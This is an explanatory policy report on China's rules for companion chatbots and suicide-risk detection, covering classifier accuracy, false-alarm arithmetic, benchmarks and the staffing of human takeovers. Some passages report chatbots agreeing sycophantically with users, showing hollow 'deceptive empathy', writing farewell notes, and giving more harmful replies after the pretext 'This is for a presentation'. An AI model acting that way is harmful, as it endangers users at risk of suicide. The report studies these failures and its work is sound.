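The Measures exempt customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and research only if the service does not involve continuing emotional interaction. Labelling a product a "homework helper" is therefore not enough to exempt it. Just Security points out that a writing assistant can become a confidant and that the Measures offer no clear way to classify it. Providers have to make much of that judgement themselves.

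If a pupil tells an exempt homework tool that she intends to kill herself, Article 13 imposes no duty on the provider, however clearly she says it. Other AI rules still apply, but the duties that Latham & Watkins list under the 2023 rules on generative AI concern training data, content moderation and complaints. The 2025 survey of school pupils found that many Chinese pupils take their troubles to general AI tools, so a narrow reading of the new rules' scope would leave out many conversations relevant to suicide prevention.

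Hong Yanqing's proposed test gave great weight to emotion recognition, so adding suicide screening alone could have brought an ordinary chatbot under the Measures. The final definition at least avoids this problem, because a brief message of support is not a continuing emotional interaction.

董 and 汪 still find the term too abstract. They suggest looking at four features:

- whether the interaction continues over many exchanges
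- whether the system adapts to a particular user's history and preferences
- whether its emotional responses go beyond the task
- whether its main purpose is to build something like a human relationship

A service would not need all four. They would also exempt characters in video games, but only if conversations stay on the game and avoid high-risk subjects such as mental health or self-harm. That exemption depends on what users talk about, which seems a better guide to suicide risk than the product's category.

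贾 and 龙 thought the Draft could apply to services based abroad. Latham & Watkins think the Measures are unlikely to, because the 2023 rules on generative AI expressly mention foreign providers and the Measures do not. If Latham & Watkins are right, Article 13 does not protect a user in China who confides in a foreign AI companion.

### Do the draft rules on digital virtual humans require a takeover?

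On 3 April 2026, a week before it issued the Measures, the CAC published separate draft rules on digital virtual humans. These are virtual figures that simulate human appearance and have features such as a voice, behaviour or personality. Software or a real person can control them. The consultation closed on 6 May, and Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, listed the CAC as still processing the responses.

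The draft does not seem to contain a takeover duty. CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) describes requirements for risk monitoring, emergency response and enough staff for the provider's scale of operations. It also mentions human review, but as a way to identify risks, which does not require the reviewer to speak to the user.

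News reports differ on whether providers must intervene when users show suicidal or self-harming tendencies and direct them to professional assistance. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, reported that they must, while The Express Tribune (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the draft only encourages them to.

A companion with an animated face could fall under both sets of rules. 段 and colleagues explain that the Measures govern how the AI interacts with people, while the virtual human draft governs the identity it presents. If the draft becomes binding in the form CGTN describes, the animated companion would have to offer professional help when a user shows suicidal *tendencies*, while a text-only companion might only have to send a calming message. This would be odd if, as 段 and colleagues argue, users often project more emotion onto companions without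 a visible form because they can imagine whatever they like.

### Why did the CAC drop the takeover?

Official statements quoted in the press do not explain the change. A CAC official cited by Legal Affairs Reference said the Measures aim to promote sound development, safeguard national security and public interests, and protect people's lawful rights. Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, gives the same aims. These aims nearly repeat Article 1 of the Measures and were also listed in the Draft's first article, so they cannot explain why the two texts differ. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) adds that the rules balance innovation with safety and the public interest, but does not mention the takeover.

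Outside observers have inferred that the changes were made for practical reasons. AI Safety in China wrote that, as it had anticipated, the final version removed requirements that industry would have found difficult to implement at scale. Geopolitechs also saw a more pragmatic approach. Singer and Sheehan had called the takeover logistically complicated in February, when the CAC was still revising the text.

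Several other changes support this explanation. The CAC exempted everyday tools and dropped the fixed annual schedule for audits of minors' data. It also renamed the "service regulation" chapter "service promotion and regulation", and 董 and 汪 note that Article 3 now gives development and security equal weight. Two of the CAC's four co-signatories are responsible for economic planning and for industry. They may have pressed for lighter duties, though there is no public evidence that they did.

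However, the CAC also made some rules stricter for industry. It banned virtual partners for minors, which removed a product from part of the market, and it extended the duty to contact families. These changes are still compatible with a concern about staffing, because software can block a minor's account or message an emergency contact, while a live takeover needs people on duty at all hours.

Cost and practicality remain the more likely reasons that takeover became optional. The CAC may instead have accepted Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger's sudden appearance could make a crisis worse, but a regulator worried about intrusion would be unlikely to tell providers to contact the families of users who had only lost money.

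## How reliably can a chatbot recognise and answer a user at risk?

Chatbots now recognise most plain statements of suicidal intent. They do worse when a user hints at it, puts it into a story or has been talking for a long time. They also often recognise a crisis without giving the help clinicians would want. Detection produces many false alarms, because only a small share of users are suicidal in any given week. Both the Draft and the Measures depend on detection, since a provider can't comfort a user or call their family until its software flags a risk.

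### How detection works

The simplest detector is software that checks every message against a list of words and phrases and raises an alert when it finds a match. This is fast and takes little computing power, and an inspector can read the list. But a list containing the character for death would flag many harmless messages, because Chinese users write 笑死 ("laughing to death") when something is funny. It would also miss "After tonight I won't bother you any more", which could signal suicidal intent but doesn't mention death.

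People label messages as risky or harmless, and a classifier learns which patterns of wording go with each label. It then scores each new message, and the provider chooses the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are fine. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

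A large language model can instead read the whole conversation and judge whether the user is at risk. This lets it connect remarks that look harmless on their own, such as a user mentioning that she has given away her cat and, an hour later, thanking the character for everything. It is slower and costs more, so it makes sense to use it only on messages that a cheaper tool has already flagged.

Ash, a chatbot that the company Slingshot AI built for mental health support, combines these methods. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, several of whom work for Slingshot, describe the process:

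1. A classifier reads each user message. Its designers tuned it to miss as little as possible, at the price of extra false alarms.
2. A slower language model checks the flagged messages and tries to weed out the false alarms.
3. If this check confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.
4. Separately, the chatbot itself looks for signs of risk and can offer crisis resources even if the classifier found nothing.

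One user explained a private code of shapes and colours for referring to self-harm, and later wrote only in that code. The classifier did not react, but the chatbot, which was the last layer of protection, recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

Some warning signs build up over weeks, and software that starts afresh with each conversation will miss them. To catch them, the provider has to keep a record of earlier signs across sessions. OpenAI said it was researching how to respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another. Keeping such a record would help a Chinese provider identify risks as Article 13 requires, but it would also mean storing sensitive information about users in distress.

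### How many users talk about suicide?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, put this at roughly 1.2 million users a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

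Newer data from Ash, a service people use for mental health support, suggest much higher rates. Stamatis and colleagues sampled 10,000 real conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A language model searched them for suicide or self-harm content, and clinicians reviewed those it flagged but the classifier had missed. The conversations flagged by both systems, plus those the clinicians confirmed, totalled 345 in September (3.5%) and 191 in December (1.9%). The fall probably means little, because the researchers applied a stricter standard to the December sample.

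These percentages aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's because they count conversations instead of users and include any self-harm risk, not only explicit intent. But the gap is large enough that a provider can't safely assume ChatGPT's rate applies to its own service. A companion service's rate may well fall between the two, but Chinese providers do not appear to have published figures.

### How many alerts would be false?

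*Sensitivity* and *specificity* measure a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of at-risk users it flags, and specificity is the share of users not at risk whom it does not flag. A false alarm is a flag on someone who is not at risk.

Suppose a service has one million weekly users and 0.15% of them express suicidal intent, as in OpenAI's estimate. Assume also that the detector has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99%. The sensitivity is roughly what Ash's classifier achieved, since it caught 456 of the conversations that the language model flagged and missed 80 that clinicians confirmed. (Clinicians did not review the 456, so the real figure could be different.) The specificity is a guess, because Stamatis and colleagues did not measure false alarms. In one week:

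- 1,500 users express suicidal intent and 998,500 do not.
- The detector flags 85% of the 1,500, which gives 1,275 true alerts. It misses 225 people.
- It also wrongly flags 1% of the 998,500, which gives 9,985 false alarms.

Only about one alert in nine is true. The result depends heavily on the specificity and on how common suicidal intent is among the users:

| Users expressing intent | Specificity | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
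|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 95% | 1,275 | 49,925 | 2.5% |
| 0.15% | 99% | 1,275 | 9,985 | 11% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,275 | about 1,000 | 56% |
| 1% | 99% | 8,500 | 9,900 | 46% |

OpenAI makes the same point with a medical comparison. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A specificity of 99% per user per week is also harder to reach than it sounds, because classifiers usually score individual messages and companion users send many of them. If a user sends 100 harmless messages a week and the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000, the user has a nearly 10% chance of being flagged at least once that week, assuming the errors are independent. To reduce that chance to 1%, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,000.

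A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. If a language model then reviewed the 11,260 alerts, kept 95% of the true ones and rejected 90% of the false ones, about 1,211 true alerts and 1,000 false alarms would remain. But the provider would miss another 64 people at risk.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. Bentley and colleagues validated VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, and its scoring guide classes a false alarm as "suboptimal" but with low potential for harm. That is reasonable when the only consequence is an unnecessary question about the user's safety, but under the Measures, a false alarm about suicidal intent could lead the provider to phone a relative of the user.

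### Explicit and indirect statements

The research company Mpathic tested six major models on 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Mpathic is paid to advise the leading labs on this problem, so it has some interest in finding weaknesses. But the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* also describes large improvements in newer chatbots' answers to direct statements from simulated young users, alongside serious failures elsewhere. In one test it covers, a chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time to a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm.

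*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 English conversations. Clinicians wrote the user's side of each conversation and set the criteria for a good reply. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for identifying the crisis. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, met only 20.2%, so a companion chatbot's safety may depend a lot on which model its provider uses.

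Chinese models do fairly well, at least in English. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, many of them under several settings, in conversations of up to 20 turns. The conversations simulated 200 cases, most involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. The combined-risk score, out of 100, covers clinical judgement and how well the model explores the danger. Scores ranged from 52.4 to 96.1 across all the models.

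| Model | Developer | Combined-risk score across settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (highest score) | Anthropic | 93.2–96.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 92.9–94.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | 89.4–90.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 87.8–90.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 86.0–89.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 81.4–84.5 |

Most models lost points for not exploring the risk enough, which includes finding out how immediate the danger is and what might protect the person. The average score for this was 79.9, compared with 99.8 for clinical judgement. Many models responded kindly without finding out how serious the situation was. Extra reasoning time did not help on average. However, in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI said it was sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models because they applied safety guidelines more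 consistently. Both could be true, since an average over many models can hide a gain in one of them.

However, Vowels and colleagues tested bare models rather than the apps people use, which may add filters, memory or human staff. A Chinese companion app could be safer or more dangerous than its underlying model.

There is less evidence in Chinese. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection* (2025) tested models on 540 transcripts of calls to a psychological support hotline in Hangzhou. The best F1 scores were 0.88 for detecting suicidal thoughts and 0.78 for identifying a suicide plan. F1 combines the share of real cases detected with the share of alerts that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. These scores are good, but people who call a crisis line are far more likely to be suicidal than people who open a companion app, so a much larger share of the same detector's alerts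 would be false on the app.

*Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) assembled 608 real statements from Chinese counselling, covering suicide, self-injury and existential distress, to test how models reply. A writer for the China Media Project put eleven increasingly worrying questions to DeepSeek, Doubao and Baidu's Ernie, in both Chinese and English. That test at least used the public products, but eleven questions can't establish an error rate. To find out whether Article 13 was working, a regulator would need something like the Ash audit, run on Chinese companion apps.

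### Long conversations and fiction

Safeguards seem to weaken as conversations grow longer, which matters for companion apps because they keep people talking. Rein and colleagues found that models met 74.2% of the weighted criteria in single exchanges and 68.5% in longer conversations. Nearly all of the longer conversations had just three user messages, so they reveal little about how models perform over extended use. The researchers also published 20 conversations of roughly 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one Google model fail. In 18 of the 20, the model committed at least one violation, most often sycophantic agreement with the user. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, this 90% is not a failure rate for ordinary use. In October 2025, OpenAI reported better results from its own test, in which its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

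None of these tests comes close to reproducing a six-month relationship with a companion chatbot. A chatbot with a record of hundreds of conversations has more evidence about its user than any tested model had, but also many more chances to drift into agreeing with them.

Fiction can cause both false alarms and missed warnings. A user writing a tragic romance may have a character announce a suicide, and a classifier that processes only that sentence will raise a false alarm. A user in real danger may also speak through a character. In one test that the youth review describes, researchers played a teenage girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity". A person would find that alarming, but it is much less clear that a classifier or a lawyer would treat it as explicit intent.

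Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, found the same weakness in a larger study that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with suicide-related stories and farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies urged the user to seek support but also supplied the harmful material. A provider whose app did this could claim to have encouraged the user to seek help, as Article 13 requires, and still have broken Article 8's ban on content that encourages or glorifies suicide.

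A flimsy excuse is sometimes enough to make a chatbot give more harmful replies. Stamatis and colleagues ran ten standard prompts about suicide and self-harm 100 times each, then told the model "This is for a presentation." The share of harmful replies rose from 0.4% to 10% for Ash and from 44% to 54% for GPT-5.1, but fell from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2. The researchers switched off Ash's separate classifier for this test, so the live app might have done better.

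### Does the chatbot help once it has noticed?

A chatbot that recognises a crisis often gives only part of the help needed. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step that clinicians wanted for connecting the user with help, such as naming a particular crisis service. Rein and colleagues note that the model still offered some route to a human in most of these conversations, but its final reply offered none in 18% of them, and it never offered one in 5.5%. The median model also met only 46% of the criteria for de-escalation, compared with 94.5% of those for avoiding harmful content.

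A model can also withdraw as a user discloses more suicide risk. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes this in a model called OLMo. The researchers tried only five of the 5,040 possible orders in which a user could reveal seven risk factors, so the behaviour may not be typical.

Companion chatbots, the main subject of the Chinese rules, appear to do worse than general ones. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* examined 15 companion and 10 general chatbots in 75 conversations with simulated teenagers. All 10 general chatbots had a content policy on self-harm, compared with 7 of the 15 companions. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that the general chatbots failed to refer the user to suitable resources in about a quarter of conversations.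 The companions scored lower on all five measures, including empathy.

Apps that advertise mental health support are not necessarily safer. Scienceline (2026) describes a test of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that nearly half of the 29 never directed a suicidal user towards emergency services. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* recounts an older experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps and judged over half the replies unhelpful or risky. Models have improved since then, but some apps still run on older ones.

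Users also report worse chatbot behaviour than the latest tests suggest. In a survey of 3,466 US adolescents, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. Respondents may have misremembered or read "encouraged" broadly, but some of the gap could come from weaker apps that researchers rarely test.

### Is explicit intent a good trigger?

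The Draft's human takeover depended on explicit intent, and the Measures still use a clear expression of intent as a trigger for contacting the family. This helps because models detect explicit statements best, and requiring one excludes most of the sad, angry or joking users who would otherwise cause false alarms.

The alternative is to have software or staff grade each user's level of danger, which even experts find difficult. Pairs of clinicians in the K-Bench study gave the same suicide-risk rating only 65.7% of the time. Across the types of risk they rated, most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, especially "high" and "imminent". Vowels and colleagues note that no available method predicts an individual's suicidal behaviour precisely enough. A rule requiring providers to call the family of everyone at "high risk" would therefore give different results depending on who did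 the rating.

But many people who die by suicide never state their intent. *The communication of suicidal intentions* (Pompili et al., 2016) pooled 36 studies of people who had died by suicide and found that about 45% had communicated their intention beforehand. The true share could be higher, because relatives may not have known or remembered everything, but some of those communications were probably too vague to count as explicit.

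People may tell a chatbot more than they tell their families. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If that is common, the 45% understates what users would tell a companion app. This is only one case, though, and there seems to be no good estimate of how often people who die by suicide had told a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts.

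The trigger also depends on what the chatbot asks. A user who writes that everyone would be better off without her has not stated an intention to kill herself. If the chatbot asks directly whether she is thinking of killing herself, she may say yes, and perhaps that she means to do it tonight. VERA-MH's scoring guide rates a failure to clarify the danger as potentially very harmful. Neither the Draft nor the Measures expressly requires the chatbot to ask, and a provider that wants to avoid calling families has a reason to build one that never does. The low K-Bench scores for exploring risk suggest that some models already fail to ask, even without that incentive.

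Explicit intent seems a defensible trigger for calling a user's family, since a mistaken call can do serious harm, but a poor one for offering help. Showing a crisis line to ten people who don't need it does little harm, so the threshold for showing it could be much lower. The Draft came closer to this arrangement because it included a middle step that the Measures dropped.

### Do reply templates help?

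A reply template appears immediately, an inspector can read it in advance, and a user can't get it to write a farewell note. It can also display China's national psychological support line, 12356, every time. By contrast, in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, only three of seven chatbots gave a user in crisis a specific number to call, and two chatbots did not suggest one until two messages after the user had disclosed suicidal thoughts.

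The therapists in that study considered generic comfort, such as "there are many reasons to stick around", unhelpful and wanted the chatbots to be more directive and to assess the risk. A chatbot that sends only a prepared message can tell the user to call someone, but it cannot ask what happened that day and respond to the answer. If the message appears every time users mention death, they may learn to scroll past it or to stop mentioning death.

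Adapted replies have their own problems, especially when they come from a character that users think of as a partner. Such a character can sound devoted but fail to mention that help exists. Keskin, Park and Bozkurt (2026), in *Deceptive Empathy in Large Language Model Responses to Suicide-Related Disclosures*, found what they call deceptive empathy in every reply from three models, while another model showed none because it refused every prompt. They warn against taking apparent empathy as evidence that a reply is safe.

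No trial seems to have compared templates with adapted replies and followed users to see who sought help. Most of the research measures how well replies match what clinicians recommend, which is a reasonable proxy for whether users seek help. For now, Ash's design, which uses both, is probably the most sensible. Its banner lists crisis resources while the chatbot continues the conversation, so a user who mentions an old suicide attempt sees where to find help and can keep talking about what they came to discuss.

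The results are encouraging, though they come largely from the company's own staff. Reviewers read a selected subset of the 20,000 conversations and found three in which a user raised self-harm and received no crisis resources, and none involving suicide. There may have been others in the conversations they didn't read. In one of the three, the user later wrote that the conversation had helped and the urge to self-harm had passed, but a regulator that checked only for the hotline number would count it as a failure.

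## What would it take for a human to take over the conversation?

A working takeover needs a trained person who can join within a minute or two at any hour, a clear message telling the user what is happening, and a way to refer the user to further help. On plausible assumptions, a service with a million weekly users would need about 56 responders. A start-up with 10,000 users would need six, although they would see only about three alerts a day. China's public hotline could take some of these users, but the largest chatbots could send it more people in a day than it now answers. The Measures let providers choose whether to offer a takeover, so those that do must solve these problems themselves.

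### From the alert to the handover

The Draft left the details of a takeover open, so any working procedure has to borrow from crisis lines. Suppose Lin, the invented user who lost her savings, writes at one in the morning that she is going to kill herself tonight. The software flags the message, stops the character from replying, and shows a hotline number with a note that a person is about to join. A responder then opens the alert and judges whether the danger looks real. If several alerts arrive together, the responder handles Lin's before that of a user who has mentioned a plan but no date, and well before that of one who seems to be writing a story.

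A reasonable time limit might be one minute to open the alert and another to join the conversation, because Lin can close the app at any time. A regulator could check this fairly easily if providers published their waiting times. The US national crisis line already publishes similar figures. 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report April 2026* (2026) gives each state's answer rate, average speed of answer and number of abandoned calls.

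The responder needs to read the flagged message, perhaps the 30 messages before it, and any emergency contact on file. Six months of romantic role play would take too long to read, and most of it would be private material the responder doesn't need. If Lin mentions an earlier suicide attempt, the responder could open older messages, and the system would log who opened them and why. Article 14 of the Draft already required access controls and security audits for this kind of data.

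Lin should learn at once that the character has stopped and a person has joined. The message should include the person's name and role, how much of the chat they can see, and whom they might contact. A responder who carried on in the character's voice might keep her talking longer, but she would be making decisions about her safety while believing she was talking to software. If she found out, she might never trust the service again.

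The responder then has to find out how immediate the danger is, where Lin is and whether anyone can stay with her. People don't always cooperate. China Daily (2025) describes a caller to a Zhengzhou hotline who refused to give her location or an emergency contact. The operator and a colleague decided to call the police, who saved her life, and the operator rang her the next day to check on her.

If Lin calms down and agrees to see a doctor, the responder can arrange a follow-up message for the next day. If she wants to keep talking, the responder can connect her to a hotline and should stay in the conversation until someone answers. If she is in immediate danger, the responder calls the police or an ambulance. Deciding when to bring the character back is harder. Keeping it away all night might deprive Lin of the one thing she finds comforting, but restoring it might return her to software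 that reinforces her belief that her family would be better off without her. The decision is better left to someone who has just spoken to her than to a timer.

Finally, the responder records when the alert arrived, when a person joined, how serious the danger seemed, what they did and how the conversation ended. The provider would need these records for its security assessment and to evaluate its takeovers. But the Draft let users delete their chat history and did not specify whether a takeover record counts as chat history. The provider could keep a separate record of the times and decisions, with little of what the user wrote.

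### Who should answer?

The provider can employ the responders, hire a crisis service, or transfer the user to a public hotline.

| | Own staff | Contracted crisis service | Live transfer to a public hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to join | Shortest, if someone is free | Short, if the contract sets a limit | Depends on the hotline's queue |
| Access to the chat | Direct | Under the contract | Probably only what the user agrees to share |
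| Crisis training | The provider has to supply it | Already in place | Already in place |
| Link to police and ambulance | The provider has to build it | Varies | Exists in many places |
| Main weakness | Expensive for small services | Quality depends on the contract | Limited capacity, mostly by phone |

The company's own staff can join fastest, and the company doesn't need to send the conversation to anyone else. But a company that sells companionship may struggle to recruit clinicians, and it has some incentive to return the user to the character quickly.

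Dozens of small apps could share one contractor's night shift, which makes contracting the obvious choice for a start-up. The Draft's limits on sharing interaction data need not rule this out. The Personal Information Protection Law lets a company entrust data to a processor that acts on its instructions, and it permits processing without consent when necessary to protect someone's life or health in an emergency.

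A public hotline has the best links to emergency services. In Fujian province, psychiatrists and therapists answer the calls, and the hotline has an arrangement with the police and ambulance services for urgent cases, according to the provincial health commission (福建省卫健委, 2025). Callers can reach a particular city's hotline by dialing its area code before the number. A provider that knew where a user lived could use the area code to connect her to people who could send help.

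China has a precedent for the transfer itself. In July 2026, Fujian linked its youth service line, 12355, with its government services line, 12345, starting with a trial in Fuzhou. Staff can now transfer callers between the lines during a call, so people who chose the wrong number no longer have to hang up, redial and explain their problem again. 12355 has professional counsellors for callers in distress (福州日报's *福建12355与12345双向联动暖心启程* (2026)). But both lines are public phone services. A transfer from a private companion app would also have to move the user from typing to speaking, and some people type because they can't bring themselves to speak or because someone is asleep in the next room.

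The most sensible arrangement is probably for the provider's staff or a contractor to join by text in the first minutes, and for the hotline to take over if the user is willing to talk.

### Do any companies do this already?

Several large companies have used human reviewers, but in the two OpenAI processes described here, the reviewers do not take over the chat. In August 2025, OpenAI explained that it sent conversations about harming other people to a small team of human reviewers, who could refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. The following month, it introduced parental controls under which trained staff review signs of acute distress in a teenager's linked account before the company alerts the parents.

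OpenAI also said in August 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT. This would be closer to a live transfer, although the user would presumably decide whether to connect.

Facebook had built more of the process, from detecting risk to connecting users with human help, years earlier. In March 2017 it let users chat with crisis organisations, including Crisis Text Line, through Messenger. Later that year it expanded its use of software to find posts suggesting suicidal intent, which staff reviewed and sometimes passed to emergency services. Connecting an app to a crisis service by text is therefore technically feasible. But Facebook's users opened the chat themselves, while the Draft would have brought in a human whether or not the user asked for one.

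### How many people would it take?

The staffing estimate starts from the earlier example of a service with a million weekly users, 0.15% of whom express suicidal intent. After a second automated check, that service had 1,211 true alerts and 1,000 false alarms a week, or 316 alerts a day, of which 45% are false.

Assume that a true alert takes 45 minutes, with 30 for the conversation and 15 for notes and follow-up. The half-hour matches a call that China Daily's *Hotline offers solace to those in distress* describes at a Beijing hospital, though typed conversations may well take longer. Assume also that a responder can dismiss a false alarm in five minutes. The calculation is then:

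1. The 173 true alerts take 7,785 minutes and the 143 false alarms take 715. Together they make about 142 hours of work a day.
2. Responders can't be busy all the time, or nobody would be free when the next alert arrived. If they are busy for 60% of their time on duty, the provider needs 236 hours of cover a day.
3. An eight-hour shift gives about seven hours of cover after breaks, so the provider has to fill 34 shifts a day.
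4. Each person works about 220 days a year, so filling those shifts every day takes about 56 people.

That puts about ten responders on duty at any moment. If alerts arrived evenly through the day, Erlang C, the standard queueing formula for call centres, implies that roughly one in eleven would have to wait, and those waits would average nearly seven minutes. So even 56 people would sometimes miss a two-minute limit. Alerts probably cluster at night, which would lengthen the waits unless more responders worked then.

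| Service | Alerts a day | Share false | Hours of work a day | Responders employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 weekly users | 3 | 45% | 1.4 | 6 |
| 1 million | 316 | 45% | 142 | 56 |
| 1 million, without the second check | 1,609 | 89% | 255 | 101 |
| 1 million, with 1% expressing intent | 1,295 | 11% | 877 | about 350 |
| 50 million | 15,800 | 45% | 7,080 | about 2,100 |

The start-up has less than an hour and a half of work a day for its responders, but keeping one on duty around the clock takes nearly six employees. That is more than ten times as many staff per user as the million-user service needs. If the responder on duty is already talking to someone, the next user has to wait. The Draft did not exempt small providers from the takeover requirement. Sharing a contractor with other providers would remove most of the staffing cost.

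A service with 50 million users can keep its staff busier because random surges matter less in a large pool, so the table assumes they are busy 80% of the time. The service would still need about 2,100 people, and finding that many with suitable training would probably be harder than paying them.

These figures are only a rough guide. OpenAI's 0.15% includes signs of *possible* planning or intent, so the Draft's narrower trigger might have produced fewer alerts. But some users would trigger several alerts in a week, and companion apps may attract more people in distress. The last possibility matters most because true cases take up most of the staff's time in every version of the calculation, even though false alarms outnumber them when there is no second check. Better software therefore can't reduce staffing much without missing people who need help.

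### What can China's hotline absorb?

The national psychological support line, 12356, is the public service best placed to receive these users. All 31 mainland provinces had opened it by 1 May 2025. It then had more than 500 lines, over 1,000 operator seats and nearly 8,000 counsellors, according to the newspaper report *从接通的一刻起，疗愈就已开始* (2025). By June 2026 it had answered more than 1.6 million calls and resolved over 10,000 crises, a National Health Commission official told Xinhua. When one city's line is busy, the system now passes the call to another city.

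China Daily's *Mental health support line launched* (2024) reports that each city-level region should have at least one hotline, with at least two operators on duty for at least 18 hours a day. Many places exceed this modest official minimum, including Fujian, where every city's line runs 24 hours a day. In Beijing, a manager of the hotline told China Daily that calls peaked between late night and about 2 am, but figures from March 2025 show that the city ran nine lines from 8 am to 6 pm and only two after that. A later commentary, *让人人享有心理健康服务*, urged hotlines to train more staff, allocate operator seats better and bring in volunteers.

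The national total counts answered calls and leaves out people who hung up while waiting, so it is unclear how many callers fail to get through. A provider that planned to rely on live transfer would need to know the answer rate, especially at night, and the published totals do not include it.

The most detailed figures for a provincial service come from Guangdong. More than 330 counsellors work in rotation on its 12356 line, which answers about 45,000 valid calls a month (南方网's *听见您的心声，广东12356心理援助热线月均有效来电4.5万余通* (2026)). If each call lasts half an hour, a counsellor spends about 68 hours a month on the phone. If most work full-time, that leaves some spare capacity on average, but not necessarily at midnight. Counsellors need a relevant professional background, must pass an assessment before they start, and receive continuing training and supervision.

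In August 2026, 15.8% of the calls Guangdong answered involved a risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. (The same article gives this as 6 calls in 100, apparently a misprint for 16.) *这条24小时服务的热线，接住了那些最绝望的时刻* (黄, 2026) reports a similar rate for what appears to be Guangzhou's hotline, with 64,000 high-risk calls out of 388,000 in 19 years, or 16.5%. Shanghai's line had handled only 246 crisis calls out of 17,000 by May 2025, about 1.4%. Callers in Shanghai are unlikely to be in crisis only a tenth as often, so the cities probably define a crisis differently. Different definitions would make it harder to agree on which chatbot users a hotline should accept.

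The extra load on hotlines could be very large. At its August rate, Guangdong's line receives about 237 high-risk calls a day. On the assumptions above, a chatbot with a million weekly users would produce 173 true alerts a day. One with 50 million would produce about 8,650, nearly three times the average of roughly 3,000 calls a day that 12356 has answered nationwide since the start of 2025. At 45 minutes each, those cases would occupy about 270 of the 1,000 seats around the clock. Many users would refuse the transfer, so the actual load would be lower, but the hotline could not take on several such services without more staff.

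China also can't quickly recruit those staff from its hospitals. Guangdong has 7,370 psychiatrists, or 5.8 for every 100,000 people. Guangzhou, its capital, has 1,317, about 7 per 100,000, according to 羊城晚报's *专业力量全覆盖，广州打通心理健康服务“最后一公里”* (2026). Counsellors don't have to be psychiatrists, but they need supervision from people with clinical experience, who also have patients to see.

Guangzhou's hotline, which has 19 full-time staff, may be the closest thing a chatbot company has to a partner. It offers support by phone, through the messaging service QQ and through a WeChat mini-program, so a user could move from one text conversation to another. It is also testing an AI model to assist its staff. 赵青 (2026) reports in *广州这条心理援助热线下沉“粤心安”站点，提供免费心理服务* that, according to the hotline's follow-up data, depression eased in more than 70% of callers after they received professional help. That is encouraging,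 but there was no comparison group, and people who call at their worst moment often feel somewhat better later anyway.

Even a successful transfer is only a first step. The head of Guangdong's mental health centre told 南方网 that 12356 provides emergency intervention and temporary emotional support. It does not diagnose callers or prescribe medicine, and it can't replace hospital treatment.

### The tree hole project

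China has already tried combining software that finds suicidal messages with people who respond to them. In Chinese, a "tree hole" is a place to confide secrets, and the term is also used for comment threads where people in despair write to one another, often under the last post of someone who has died. In 2018 Huang Zhisheng, an AI researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, began using software to search such threads on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform.

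The software rates each message from 1 to 10 according to how close the writer seems to attempting suicide. Volunteers then try to contact the people at greatest risk, or their relatives, friends or the police. BBC News reported in November 2019 that the project had about 600 volunteers, who said they had saved nearly 700 people in 18 months.

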